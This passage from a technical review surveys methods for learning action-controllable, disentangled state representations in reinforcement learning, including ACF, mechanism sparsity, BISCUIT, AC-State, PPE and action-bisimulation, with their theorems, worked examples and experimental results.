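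A drawback of this version is that it has no built-in preference between the pair x, y and the pair x + y, x − y, which the original selectivity measure could distinguish. In the example, rotating the representation and all four vectors by 45 degrees leaves S unchanged, because rotation preserves inner products. S also stays the same with the paper's other choice for A, which depends on the distance between φ and the change in the representation.

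Both papers tested the vector version in MazeBase, a collection of simple two-dimensional games, using 64 × 64 pixel images and a two-number representation. The agent could move up, down, left and right, and had a duplicate "up" action and a diagonal one. The learned changes formed four main clusters, one for each direction. Both "up" actions fell into the same cluster, and the diagonal had no significant cluster of its own. Horizontal and vertical moves changed the representation at right angles to each other, so the agent's position could be read from it.

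However, the individual features need not match the coordinates. *Independently Controllable Factors* explains that the network's output function places the changes at the corners of a hypercube, which in two dimensions is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). A move towards any corner changes both numbers equally, so each feature would have a selectivity of 0.5 under the original measure. This fits Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' assessment that the method had only limited success in fully aligning the representation of a two-dimensional grid with the true coordinates.

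Even so, this arrangement is useful for prediction. Adding the change for "right" to the current representation and decoding the result produces an image of the agent one cell to the right. The difference between a starting image and a goal image can also be broken down into moves, although this does not give their order.

Thomas and colleagues also trained three-step policies, together with a model that predicted the final representation from h and φ. In the trajectory they show, the prediction matched the actual final state. In another example, on a 4 × 4 grid, a single φ appeared to make the agent move down two cells and repeatedly toggle a switch. When a random action moved the agent off the switch, the policy brought it back.

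These are individual examples, and Thomas and colleagues report that training was unstable and had many settings to tune. The network often generated fewer kinds of change than were possible, and policies that were meant to be random tended to settle on a single action. They also suggest that the independence requirement may be too strict.

### Learning the features first

Some of this instability may come from learning features and policies at the same time, since each has to adapt to changes in the other. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018) separated the two. The agent first trained a variational autoencoder on images of another agent's activity. It then controlled a simulated arm in a scene with two balls, one that it could grasp and one that moved randomly.

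The agent set itself target values for groups of features and practised reaching them. It concentrated on the groups where it was improving fastest and chose a group at random 10% of the time. Learning progress was high for features of the graspable ball and low for those of the wandering ball. Learning progress is a better test of control than selectivity, because a feature that changes by itself does not become easier to set to a chosen value. But the first stage has to separate the factors from images alone, and Locatello and colleagues proved that this cannot be guaranteed.

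Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) also learned the features first in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*. They divided each feature's range into bins and trained one policy to reach each bin. With three features, such as horizontal position, vertical position and colour, and five bins for each, this takes 15 policies. There are 6³ = 216 possible tasks, because a task can specify one of the five bins for each feature or ignore that feature.

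For a new task, the agent estimates how well each stored policy would do after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can achieve all 216 tasks if the agent can control each feature optimally without affecting the others. The guarantee applies only when the order of the steps does not matter, as in putting toys in a box but not in cooking a meal. It would not apply to the robot and the box in the corridor either, because the robot cannot push the box without moving itself.

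## Recovering the factors by comparing an action with doing nothing

The selectivity objective counts things that move by themselves as effects of the action. Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), the method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing.

The ACF paper introduces the idea with a desk lamp that has two switches. One turns the lamp on or off, and the other changes its colour between warm and cold. The lamp also sometimes turns on or changes colour by itself. Flipping the power switch makes the lamp much more likely to light than leaving both switches alone, but does not affect its colour. This comparison isolates power as one factor, and flipping the other switch isolates colour. The lamp's weight and shape are also factors, but neither switch changes them, so ACF does not try to separate them.

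### Why the other factors cancel

ACF needs a no-op, which is an action a₀ that leaves the environment to itself. It assumes that the probability of the next state splits into one term per factor:

T(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ T(s′ᵢ | s, a) · ∏ⱼ T(s′ⱼ | s, a₀)

Here i runs over the factors that action a affects in state s, and j runs over all the others, which behave as if the agent had done nothing. If the action affects only factor k, dividing by the probability under the no-op cancels every other term:

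T(s′ | s, a) / T(s′ | s, a₀) = T(s′ₖ | s, a) / T(s′ₖ | s, a₀)

Suppose an unlit lamp lights with probability 0.95 if the agent flips the power switch and 0.05 if it does not, and changes colour with probability 0.02 either way. The probability that the lamp lights and changes colour is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 with the switch and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 without it, a ratio of 19. The probability that it lights and keeps its colour is 0.931 with the switch and 0.049 without it, also a ratio of 19. The ratio depends on whether the lamp lights, not on whether its colour changes.

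The agent sees images rather than factors, but the ratio is the same. The probability density of an image is the density of the underlying state times a correction for how much the mapping from states to images stretches space at that point. This correction doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels as well. The term for a second robot that wanders about the room regardless of the agent's action also cancels.

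The no-op must sometimes lead to the same outcomes as the action. If an idle robot always stays at position 3 and "right" always takes it to 4, the denominator, which is the no-op's probability of reaching 4, is zero. ACF adds noise to the representations during training, which can make the outcomes overlap. *IADD-TR* (2026) also anchors its model to a zero action and states the requirement explicitly in its guarantee, which holds only where data from the zero action cover the next states that other actions can produce.

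### Energies and losses

ACF has an encoder and a set of small networks, one for each feature. Network i outputs an energy E(z′ᵢ, a, z), which scores how plausible the value z′ᵢ is after action a in the current representation z. In ACF, a higher energy means a more probable value. The model of the dynamics is

T(z′ | z, a) ∝ exp( Σᵢ E(z′ᵢ, a, z) )

Each network receives the whole current representation but only one feature of the next. Adding energies is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the model treats the next values of the features as independent given the current representation and the action.

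The same energies enter three main losses. The ratio loss trains one yes-or-no classifier for each action except the no-op. The classifier's log-odds are

Σᵢ [ E(z′ᵢ, a, z) − E(z′ᵢ, a₀, z) ] + log [ π(a | z) / π(a₀ | z) ]

The first part is the model's log-ratio between the action and the no-op. The second corrects for how often the data-collecting policy π chose each of them, and a separate network estimates these frequencies. Transitions that followed action a are positive examples, and those that followed any other action are negative.

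The contrastive forward loss trains the model to pick the true next representation out of a batch, given z and a. The inverse loss trains it to identify which action led from z to z′, with each action's probability proportional to π(a | z) exp(Σᵢ E(z′ᵢ, a, z)). Together, these losses preserve the information needed to predict the effects of actions, without a decoder, but they can fit a rotated set of factors equally well.

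The ratio loss does not quite match the derivation. It trains the classifier to separate "right" from all the other actions, whereas separating it from the no-op alone would give the ratio above. The ideal log-odds therefore compare "right" with a mixture of the no-op, "forward" and the rest, and they depend on the robot's vertical position as well as its horizontal one. The inverse loss is closer to the derivation because, at its minimum, the energy difference between any action and the no-op is exactly the log-ratio of their probabilities.

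### The identifiability theorem

The theorem applies to an encoder that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. It guarantees that each feature is an invertible function of a single factor, with a different factor for each feature, if four conditions hold:

1. The possible states form a connected region, and the mapping from states to images is smooth with a smooth inverse.
2. Every factor has an action that affects it, and the ratio between that action and the no-op varies with the factor's next value.
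3. The energies match the true dynamics.
4. For each action, the energy difference from the no-op varies with at most one feature.

The proof differentiates the log-ratio with respect to both the factors and the features. Let J be the matrix whose entry in row r and column i is the rate at which feature r changes with factor i. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the factors equals Jᵀ times the gradient with respect to the features. If an action affects only factor 1, the gradient with respect to the factors has one nonzero entry. By condition 4, the gradient with respect to the features also has only one, say for feature r. Row r of J must therefore have a single nonzero entry, so feature r depends only on factor 1. Repeating this with an action for each factor matches every feature to a factor. Because J varies continuously and always has an inverse, the matching is the same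 throughout a connected region.

Condition 4 rules out mixed features that can satisfy the other three conditions. Suppose the robot is at (3, 2), and its next position after the no-op follows a bell curve around that point with variance 1 in each direction. The action "right" moves the centre to (4, 2), so the log-ratio is x′ − 3.5, which depends on one coordinate. With the mixed features u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, the same log-ratio is (u′ + v′)/√2 − 3.5. This depends on both features, so they violate condition 4, but they satisfy the other three because a round bell curve has the same shape in any rotated coordinates.

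ACF does not enforce condition 4, so whether it holds depends on the learned solution. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that their ratio loss encourages it. In their 2025 preprint, they suggested that the classifiers compete to capture what makes each action distinct. In the published version, they add that the negative examples from other actions push each classifier towards its own feature, because sharing a feature would make the actions harder to tell apart.

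The bell-curve example is a problem for this conjecture. All three losses depend on the energies only through their sum over features, and energies that match the true dynamics have the same sum for u and v as for x and y, so each loss has the same value for both encodings. The actions are also equally easy to tell apart in both, since "right" raises u + v and "forward" raises u − v. If training in such a world tends to produce the true coordinates rather than u and v, something else must be the cause, perhaps the output function that keeps every feature between −1 and 1.

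The other conditions are also restrictive. Of the four environments in the experiments, only Grid2D has a continuous state space. The others place objects in separate cells, so their states do not form a connected region. Condition 1 also rules out occlusion, such as a gate that hides the box from the camera. Condition 2 excludes any world with an uncontrollable factor, including the room with its gate and screen. For each factor, the proof needs an action that affects only that factor, and Taxi has no action that affects only the passenger's position.

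Condition 3 requires data from all over the state space. ACF's experiments used 150,000 transitions per environment, collected to cover the states and actions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) illustrates why coverage matters. It studies a method that trains an encoder without a decoder and pushes its features towards a bell-curve distribution, and it proves that such features can match the true state up to a linear transformation. In tests on a simulated arm, the features did so with data from random motion that spread evenly over the states, but not with data from a policy that pursued a goal.

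### Results on four small worlds

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on 32 × 32 pixel images. In Grid2D, an agent moves in four directions on a plane. FourRooms adds walls and lets the agent rotate, so it has a third controllable factor. Taxi has a 5 × 5 grid and one passenger, and DoorKey adds a key and a locked door.

The experiments compared ACF with three other methods. Generalised contrastive learning (GCL) is a standard contrastive approach to disentanglement. Disentanglement via mechanism sparsity (DMS) learns which actions and factors affect which factors, and penalises every connection. Markov state abstractions combine forward and inverse losses but do not aim for disentanglement. Each method was run with 50 random combinations of settings, using five seeds for each combination.

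For each feature and factor, a probe predicted the factor from that feature alone. The score is R², the share of the factor's variation that the probe explains, corrected for what the other true factors already predict. The correction matters in Taxi, for example, because the passenger rides in the taxi. An algorithm then paired features with factors to maximize the total score. The table shows the average score of the pairs, ideally 1, followed by the largest score outside the pairs, ideally 0.

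| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 / 0.000 | 0.792 / 0.014 | 0.635 / 0.348 | 0.494 / 0.709 |
| GCL | 0.982 / 0.002 | 0.151 / 0.083 | 0.532 / 0.526 | 0.402 / 0.457 |
| DMS | 0.632 / 0.072 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.215 / 0.221 | 0.220 / 0.517 |
| Markov | 0.521 / 0.874 | 0.081 / 0.061 | 0.281 / 0.313 | 0.128 / 0.310 |

ACF has the highest average in every environment, although GCL does almost as well on Grid2D. ACF's clearest win is on FourRooms, where "forward" changes a different coordinate depending on which way the agent faces. DMS assumes that each action always affects the same factors, and it struggled to converge there. A low score outside the pairs is informative only when the score for paired features is high, and DMS scored 0.000 on both.

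On DoorKey, ACF's largest score outside the pairs is worse than every other method's. At least one feature explains about 70% of the variation in a factor that belongs to a different feature. The average score outside the pairs is only 0.032, so the high scores are concentrated in a few feature-factor combinations. The door's position, which the agent cannot change, may be part of the problem. The paper argues that ACF need not disentangle it, and notes that DMS can partly identify it from how the factors influence one another.

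ACF does better on DoorKey under a different test, which replaces one feature at a time with its average value and measures how much worse a probe that uses all the features becomes. Two scores from this test measure how close the match between features and factors is to one-to-one, with 1 being ideal. ACF scores 0.47 and 0.48, compared with 0.27 and 0.29 for GCL. ACF is therefore the best of the four methods on DoorKey by most measures, but it is far from recovering the factors.

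### Which parts of ACF matter

An ablation study removed one loss at a time on DoorKey:

| Version | Average of pairs | Largest outside pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 | 0.235 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 | 0.192 |
| Without the policy loss | 0.463 | 0.230 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 | 0.103 |
| Per-feature energies with the Markov losses | 0.486 | 0.264 |

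The figures for full ACF differ from the 0.494 and 0.709 reported in the main comparison for the same environment and number of seeds. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is safest to compare the rows only with each other.

The paper concludes that every loss plays an important role, but the evidence for the ratio loss is weak. Removing it lowers the average by 0.057, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The forward loss matters far more. One likely reason for the ratio loss's small effect is that the inverse loss pushes the same energies towards the same ratios, so when either is removed, the other still has that effect. Removing both would test the central idea better, but the study does not include that version.

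The planning experiment tested whether the factors are useful. In Taxi, the researchers froze each encoder and trained models on its output to predict the next representation and the reward. One kind of model used all the features to predict each feature. The other first learned which features depend on which, then predicted each feature using only the ones it depends on. Two simple planners then chose actions by simulating many possible action sequences.

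The true factors gave the best returns, and ACF came second with both planners. The model that looks for dependencies worked significantly better on ACF's features than on the other learned features, as expected if ACF's features are closer to the real factors. However, GCL's features had slightly lower prediction error than ACF's. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that GCL may have lost information needed for the task, which would make its features easier to predict but less useful. The experiment covers only one small environment.

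### Making sparsity part of the objective

DMS, the baseline that failed on FourRooms, has a stronger theoretical basis than ACF in one respect, because it enforces sparsity directly. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*. They train a variational autoencoder together with a graph that has arrows from each action to the factors it affects, and from each factor to the factors whose next values depend on it. Training penalises the number of arrows.

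Mixed features need more arrows than the true factors do. If "right" changes only x, the true graph has one arrow from that action, but the graph for u and v has two. According to the theorem, a model recovers the factors if it fits the data exactly, has no more arrows than the true graph, and the true graph and dynamics meet some further conditions. Lachapelle and colleagues loosely describe this as a formal justification for the approach of Thomas and colleagues.

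Experiments on synthetic data with ten factors support the theory. With a suitable penalty, the method's learned features matched the true factors better than the baselines' features did, but without a penalty it did about as well as the baselines. Most baselines recovered only linear mixtures of the factors, as the theory predicts. A penalty that is too strong removes real arrows, and one that is too weak keeps false ones.

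*CausalWAM* (2026) proves a similar point for the different problem of finding which parts of the state cause an agent's actions. Without a sparsity constraint, a learned model that fits the data is guaranteed to include the necessary connections, but it can also include false ones.

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer version of the theory that covers actions that separate only some of the factors. If some action affects factor i but not factor j, the feature learned for i contains nothing about j. In the room, walking changes the robot's position but not the box's, so the robot's feature contains nothing about the box. No action moves the box without moving the robot, so the box's feature may still contain the robot's position. For example, it could be the gap between them, a mixture that the selectivity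 objective also allowed.

By this rule, an action that affects only one factor is enough to isolate that factor, even if the others remain mixed. Full disentanglement is also possible when every action affects more than one factor. Suppose there are three factors, and three actions that affect factors 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, respectively. For any two factors, some action affects one but not the other, so under the theory all three can be separated. ACF's theorem does not cover this case.

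However, when an action affects several factors, the theory requires the proportions of its effects to vary enough across situations. If a push always shifted the robot and the box by the same amounts, one mixed feature could account for its whole effect.

Arrows between factors can also help identify factors that no action affects. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a robot, a tree and a ball. The tree can block the robot and deflect the ball, and the robot can kick the ball, but neither moves the tree. This pattern is enough to separate all three positions, even without the actions. If the robot also follows the ball, so that each influences the other, their positions can remain mixed. In principle, the same approach could recover the room's gate, a factor that ACF's theorem excludes.

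### Actions as interventions

In causal terms, an action that changes how a factor behaves is an intervention on that factor. Causal representation learning aims to recover causal variables from observations such as images, often by comparing data with and without interventions. Here, the no-op provides the data without interventions, and every other action is an intervention whose targets the learner may not know. Lachapelle and colleagues include this setting as a special case, with a zero action as the baseline, and ACF's theorem is close to a special case of theirs.

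In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether intervening helps in an easier setting, where the learner has labels for the variables and needs to find only the arrows between them. In a simulated domino task, 1,800 extra records from interventions were enough to recover the true graph. The same number of extra passive observations left the direction of six arrows undecided. This supports intervening rather than only observing, but it does not show that actions can reveal the variables themselves.

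*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) recovers the variables and excludes rotated features without counting arrows. It assumes that each factor behaves in exactly two ways, one when the agent interacts with it and one when it does not. If "right" adds 1 to x, "forward" adds 1 to y, and the agent can do either, both or neither, then the expected change in x or y is always 0 or 1. The rotated features u and v each have three possible expected changes, which are 0, 0.71 or 1.41 for u and −0.71, 0 or 0.71 for v. A single binary variable can describe the change in x or y but not in u or v, so a model with one binary variable per feature has to use the true coordinates.

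The theorem requires that no factor's switch be determined by another's, which excludes two factors that the agent always affects together. It also requires the effects to vary enough. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, for example, the effect of an interaction must depend on the previous state in a different way for each factor. If the switches do not depend on the state, as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions can be enough to recover K factors. Lippe and colleagues confirmed this in a synthetic environment, where BISCUIT recovered six factors from four sets of interactions and nine from five.

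BISCUIT also did well in more realistic scenes. In a simulated kitchen with 18 factors, the average score of its matched pairs was 0.96, compared with 0.61 for DMS. It could not fully separate the positions of a plate and an egg, probably because the agent can pick up only one at a time. In a simulation of a robot with three fingers, BISCUIT scored 0.97 and DMS scored 0.32. Some of that gap may come from image quality, since the baselines failed to reconstruct the arms and the cube, while BISCUIT used an autoencoder trained beforehand.

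BISCUIT lets one action affect several factors, and which factors it affects can depend on the state, so Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues overstate its restrictions when they say it assumes a one-to-one mapping between actions and factors. BISCUIT does require that an action switch each factor between only two modes. Its theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that can move left, move right or stay still, because the robot's horizontal position has three modes. Some violations are tolerable in practice. BISCUIT still identified the factors in the three-fingered robot experiment, where collisions had many different effects.

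| | ACF | Mechanism sparsity | BISCUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors one action may affect, in the theorem | one | several | several |
| Affected factors may depend on the state | yes | no | yes |
| What excludes mixed features | each action's ratio uses one feature, which training does not enforce | fewest arrows, which training enforces | one two-way switch per feature |
| Factors that no action affects | not covered | covered for some graphs | not covered |
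| Uses a decoder | no | yes | yes |

All three theories assume that, given the previous state and the action, the factors do not affect one another within a single time step. This assumption fails when a robot moves and pushes a box in the same step, because the box's new position then depends on the robot's new position. Some work on still images does not make this assumption. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists results for factors that cause one another, including several in which the learner does not know which factors the interventions target. However, Lachapelle and colleagues point out that many such results require each intervention to affect a single factor.

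These theorems also mostly assume unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) give guarantees for finite samples in *Beyond identifiability*. They show that a number of interventions logarithmic in the size of the problem is enough to recover the factors, their causal graph and the unknown targets, even when each intervention affects several factors. But their method recovers a mixing matrix, so it requires observations to be linear combinations of the factors. Camera images are not, because moving a box one cell to the right changes some pixels from floor to box and others from box to floor.

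## Predicting the action from its effect

These theories all concern how to give each factor its own feature. Training an encoder together with an inverse model, which predicts the action from the representations before and after it, aims only to keep whatever matters for control and drop the rest, however the features are arranged.

### Why the screen drops out

Let s be the endogenous state, which contains everything relevant to control, and let ξ be the exogenous state, such as the picture on the screen. Suppose the agent chooses its actions with a policy π that ignores the screen. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent took action a, given the states before and after it, is

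P(a | s, ξ, s′, ξ′) = π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a) T(ξ′ | ξ) / Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, b) T(ξ′ | ξ)

The term T(ξ′ | ξ) is the same for every action, so it cancels. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on s and s′, and an encoder that represents the screen predicts the action no better than one that omits it. This is true even if the screen shows a film whose next frame is easy to predict, although a contrastive forward loss would encourage the encoder to represent such a film. Lamb and colleagues prove the same result for observations several steps apart.

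However, representing the screen does not make the prediction worse either. An encoder that copied the whole image would predict the action just as well, so Lamb and colleagues add a bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation can hold. Training then favors leaving the screen out.

The gate is a harder case, because a one-step inverse model needs the gate's state only when the robot is in certain places. Suppose the robot is facing the gate and stays where it is. If the floor is clear on its other three sides, the action must have been "forward", and knowing that the gate is shut adds nothing. If there is a wall on its left, the action could have been "forward" or "left" when the gate is shut, but only "left" when it is open, so knowing the gate's state improves the prediction. When the robot is across the room, the gate's state makes no difference to the prediction.

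The approach became widely known through the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak, Agrawal, Efros and Darrell (2017), which rewards an agent for reaching situations that a forward model predicts badly. If the forward model predicted raw images, the agent could earn reward endlessly from a flickering screen, so the model predicts learned features instead. Ivashkov and colleagues explain that only the inverse model's errors train these features, and that the agent's policy has a separate encoder. The module uses the features only to compute the curiosity reward, whereas later methods use features learned this way as the agent's state.

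### One step is too few

Efroni and colleagues warn that a one-step inverse model can also discard things the agent controls. Lamb and colleagues saw this happen with a real robot arm that moved between positions in a three-by-three grid, with walls between some of them. The arm had five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Its surroundings included flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp, four toy drinking birds and a television playing a video. The arm acted at random for six hours, producing 14,000 samples.

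The one-step model failed to distinguish the three positions in the middle row. Walls prevent the arm from moving directly between them, so it has to go through another row. If the arm was at the top left and is now in the middle row, the action was "down", and the inverse model can predict this without identifying which middle position the arm reached. The encoder can therefore give all three positions the same representation without increasing the loss.

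Looking two steps ahead reveals the difference. Suppose the arm starts at the top centre and can move freely along the top row. It can reach the middle left in two steps only by starting with "left", and the middle right only by starting with "right". To predict the first action, the encoder has to distinguish these two end positions.

Lamb and colleagues' multi-step method, AC-State, fixed the problem. The table shows how accurately a probe recovered the arm's true position from each representation and how far the learned transitions were from the real ones.

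| Method | Position accuracy | Error in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| Contrastive | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| Forward model of images | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| Autoencoder | 20.82% | 82.2% |

Both inverse models ignored the television and the lights. The one-step model's weakness was only that it ignored too much.

### Predicting the whole path

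Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), the earlier method of Efroni and colleagues, predicts the agent's entire sequence of actions. It works in episodes of fixed length that start from nearly the same endogenous state each time. Suppose PPE already has one sequence of actions, or path, to each endogenous state that the agent can reach in h − 1 steps. The next round has four stages:

1. Extend every path by every possible action.
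2. Follow the extended paths at random and record the final observation each time.
3. Train a classifier to predict the path from the final observation.
4. If the classifier cannot tell two paths apart, delete one of them, because both lead to the same endogenous state.

Suppose there are four extended paths, of which the first two lead to state A, the third to B and the fourth to C. Given an image of A, an ideal classifier assigns the paths probabilities of ½, ½, 0 and 0. The screen doesn't help the classifier, since its picture at step h has the same distribution whichever path the agent followed. PPE compares two paths by the average absolute difference between their predicted probabilities. The difference is 0 for the first two paths, so PPE deletes one of them. It is 0.5 for any two paths that lead to different states, well above the deletion threshold of 0.16.

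Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PPE finds paths that reach every endogenous state about as reliably as any policy could. The number of episodes it needs is on the order of

S²A²H ln(|F|SAH/δ)

Here S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, and |F| the number of classifiers that training can choose from. The number of exogenous states does not appear, so a second flickering screen would not directly increase the data required.

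The guarantee assumes that the classifiers under consideration include the ideal one and the endogenous state changes almost deterministically. With 20 states and 10 steps, the transition probabilities from any state may differ from deterministic ones by at most 1/800 in total. The proof also depends on the paths being fixed in advance, because an agent that reacted to what it saw could let the screen influence its path.

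The main experiment was a simulated combination lock with ten actions. At each step the agent could be in one of two good states, each with its own correct action, and any wrong action led to a bad state from which it could not recover. PPE solved locks of every length tested, up to 40 steps. A one-step inverse model and a contrastive method both failed to solve even 5-step locks within 500,000 episodes. A standard algorithm with an exploration bonus solved locks of up to 10 steps.

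PPE has to restart the agent repeatedly, which makes it awkward for a robot that runs continuously. Levine and colleagues add that PPE learns a different representation for each time step, so a position the robot visits at steps 3 and 7 gets two unrelated representations.

### AC-State

AC-State needs no restarts. It takes an observation xₜ and another from k steps later, and predicts the first action the agent took on the way:

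L(f) = E[ −log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k) ]

Here f is the encoder, and training draws k at random between 1 and some maximum K and gives it to the inverse model as an input. AC-State selects the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among all those that minimise the loss. In practice, Lamb and colleagues approximate this by adding noise to the representation and then rounding it to the nearest entry in a learned list of codes.

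They prove that the true endogenous state is sufficient to minimise the loss, by the cancellation shown earlier. Their second theorem states that no coarser grouping of observations can do so, which would mean that AC-State recovers exactly the endogenous state. The assumptions are:

- Each observation determines both the endogenous and the exogenous state, and the two evolve independently.
- The number of endogenous states is finite, and they change deterministically.
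- The agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within D steps, and K is at least D.
- The policy that collects the data ignores the exogenous state and sometimes takes every action in every endogenous state.
- The data is unlimited, and training finds the best encoder.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions rule out continuous control and irreversible events, such as a robot getting permanently stuck. They also consider the method infeasible for arms with many joints or scenes with several movable objects. Ten objects with ten possible positions each would have ten billion combinations, and every combination would need its own code.

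The codes are useful for exploration in small worlds. Lamb and colleagues gave the agent in their nine-maze environment four extra actions that send it back to its starting point, so an agent acting at random rarely gets far. An agent that used AC-State's codes to plan routes to rarely visited places reached all 68 positions in its maze within 25,000 samples. Agents that used an autoencoder, a contrastive representation or a forward model of images reached between 20 and 25 positions. AC-State needed some spare codes to learn the transitions without error. The error was 4.4% with 70 codes for the 68 positions, and zero with 80.

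### Where several steps are not enough

Levine and colleagues found that the second theorem is wrong as stated, because looking D steps ahead is not always enough. In their four-state example with a long loop and a short one, D is 3, but the agent cannot choose between c and d until the fourth step. Before then, at most one of the two is possible at each step, and the inverse model is given the number of steps that have passed. With K = 3, AC-State therefore gives c and d the same code.

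A larger K solves this example, and Levine and colleagues' bound of 2D² + D steps is enough in any world that is not periodic. They also constructed worlds in which AC-State fails for every K below roughly D²/2, which is 200 steps when D is 20.

In a periodic world, the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps, such as three, and there may be no K large enough. Suppose the agent can choose between two three-step loops at A, one through B and C and the other through D and E, and its actions have no effect anywhere else. The inverse model can recover the choice at A from the loop the agent is on, and k already gives the agent's place in that loop. AC-State therefore merges B with C, and D with E. The merged codes are useless for planning, because the code for B and C leads sometimes to A and sometimes back to itself.

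The repair is to add a forward model that predicts the next code. Levine and colleagues call the result ACDF, and its extra loss is

E[ −log g(φ(xₜ₊₁) | φ(xₜ), aₜ) ]

where φ is the encoder and g the forward model. If B and C are equally common, predicting what follows their merged code is a coin toss, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Giving them separate codes reduces this to zero. The forward model does not bring the screen back, because it predicts codes and not images. An encoder that represented a randomly flickering screen would have a higher forward loss, and one that represented a predictable film would use extra codes without reducing the loss.

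Levine and colleagues prove that, with this addition and a large enough K, any encoder that minimises the combined loss is correct, under assumptions otherwise close to those of AC-State. They tested both methods on the original nine mazes and on a periodic version. Both methods learned a usable encoder in all 20 training runs on the original. On the periodic version, AC-State succeeded in 1 run out of 20 and ACDF in 19.

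The paper describes AC-State's failures as edge cases. If the agent can stay put in even one state, K = D should be enough, and a robot that can bump into a wall meets this condition. But in small simulations, the forward model also reduced the data needed in cases where AC-State would have worked without it.

### Extending one step by recursion

An action is harder to predict from a state further in the future. Suppose a robot in a long corridor moves left or right at random for 100 steps and ends up 10 cells to the right. It must have moved right 55 times and left 45 times, so the probability that it moved right first is only 55%. Over this many steps, the action provides very little training signal.

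Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, instead keep the one-step inverse model and extend its reach by recursion. They start from bisimulation, an older way of grouping states, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and the same actions lead to equivalent states. Their version, action-bisimulation, replaces the reward with the one-step representation ψ. The distance between states i and j is

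d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(sᵢ) − ψ(sⱼ)‖₁ + c · E_a[ W₁( p(· | sᵢ, a), p(· | sⱼ, a) ) ]

The first term is the difference between the one-step representations. The second is the distance between the next states, averaged over all actions, each equally likely. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which in a deterministic world is the distance d between the two next states. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

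Suppose two rooms are identical except for one obstacle. When the robot is next to the obstacle, ψ differs between the rooms because one of the robot's moves is blocked in only one of them. Let the distance between the corresponding states in the two rooms be 1 there, and let c be 0.8. One move further away, ψ is the same in both rooms, but one of the four actions takes the robot next to the obstacle, which contributes 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 to the distance. Two moves away, the same route contributes 0.04. The obstacle's effect on the representation therefore shrinks gradually as the robot moves away, whereas a one-step model omits the obstacle as soon as the robot is no longer next to it.

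The recursion would also separate the arm's three middle positions, which a one-step model represents identically. "Up" moves the arm from each of them to a different position in the top row, and the one-step model distinguishes those top-row positions.

Rudolph and colleagues first train an encoder, ψ, with a one-step inverse model and a penalty on large values. They then train a second encoder so that the distance between any two of its outputs matches d, using a forward model to predict the next representations. They prove that repeatedly applying the formula converges to a unique distance.

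Their perturbation maps show which parts of a grid affect each encoder's representation. With the agent in the middle of the grid, they add or remove an obstacle at one cell, measure how much the representation changes, and repeat this for every cell. For the one-step encoder, only the cells directly next to the agent cause a noticeable change. For action-bisimulation, the sensitive region extends several cells out. The maps come from an environment with randomly placed obstacles. In a fixed maze, changes in places that the agent cannot reach would have little effect on the method's representation.

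The longer horizon also helped agents learn tasks. Rudolph and colleagues pretrained encoders on random actions and then trained agents to navigate a grid, a continuous maze and photorealistic scans of houses. Agents that started with action-bisimulation needed fewer samples than those that started with one-step or k-step inverse models, an autoencoder or a contrastive encoder. The advantage grew when video played behind the maze. With the video playing, the k-step model grouped states by their backgrounds, perhaps because successive frames resemble each other.

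AC-State, a k-step model, worked almost perfectly with random actions on the robot arm, where all nine positions are a few moves apart, so this comparison does not show that k-step models do badly on random data in general. Action-bisimulation builds on ψ, and Rudolph and colleagues say its main limitation is that the one-step model may miss some of the controllable features.

### The sensorimotor world model

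Ivashkov and colleagues also combine a one-step inverse model with a forward model, but for continuous actions and without a list of codes. Their sensorimotor world model minimises

L = E‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ E‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

where z is the representation, g the forward model and h the inverse model. The encoder learns from both terms.

If the encoder collapses, the forward term can be zero, but the inverse model can do no better than predict the average action, so its error equals the variance of the actions. If the actions are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in each of two directions, this error is 2/3. Any encoder that allows a smaller error must carry some information about the action, so it cannot have collapsed completely.

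The inverse term neither rewards nor penalises representing an unpredictable screen, but the forward term penalises it because the forward model cannot predict the screen's next picture. In the experiments with moving dots, this penalty was enough to make the encoder ignore a dot that moved at random. The same penalty could also discourage the encoder from representing a gate that opens at random. Representing the gate helps the forward model predict the robot's next position, but the gate's next state adds to the error.

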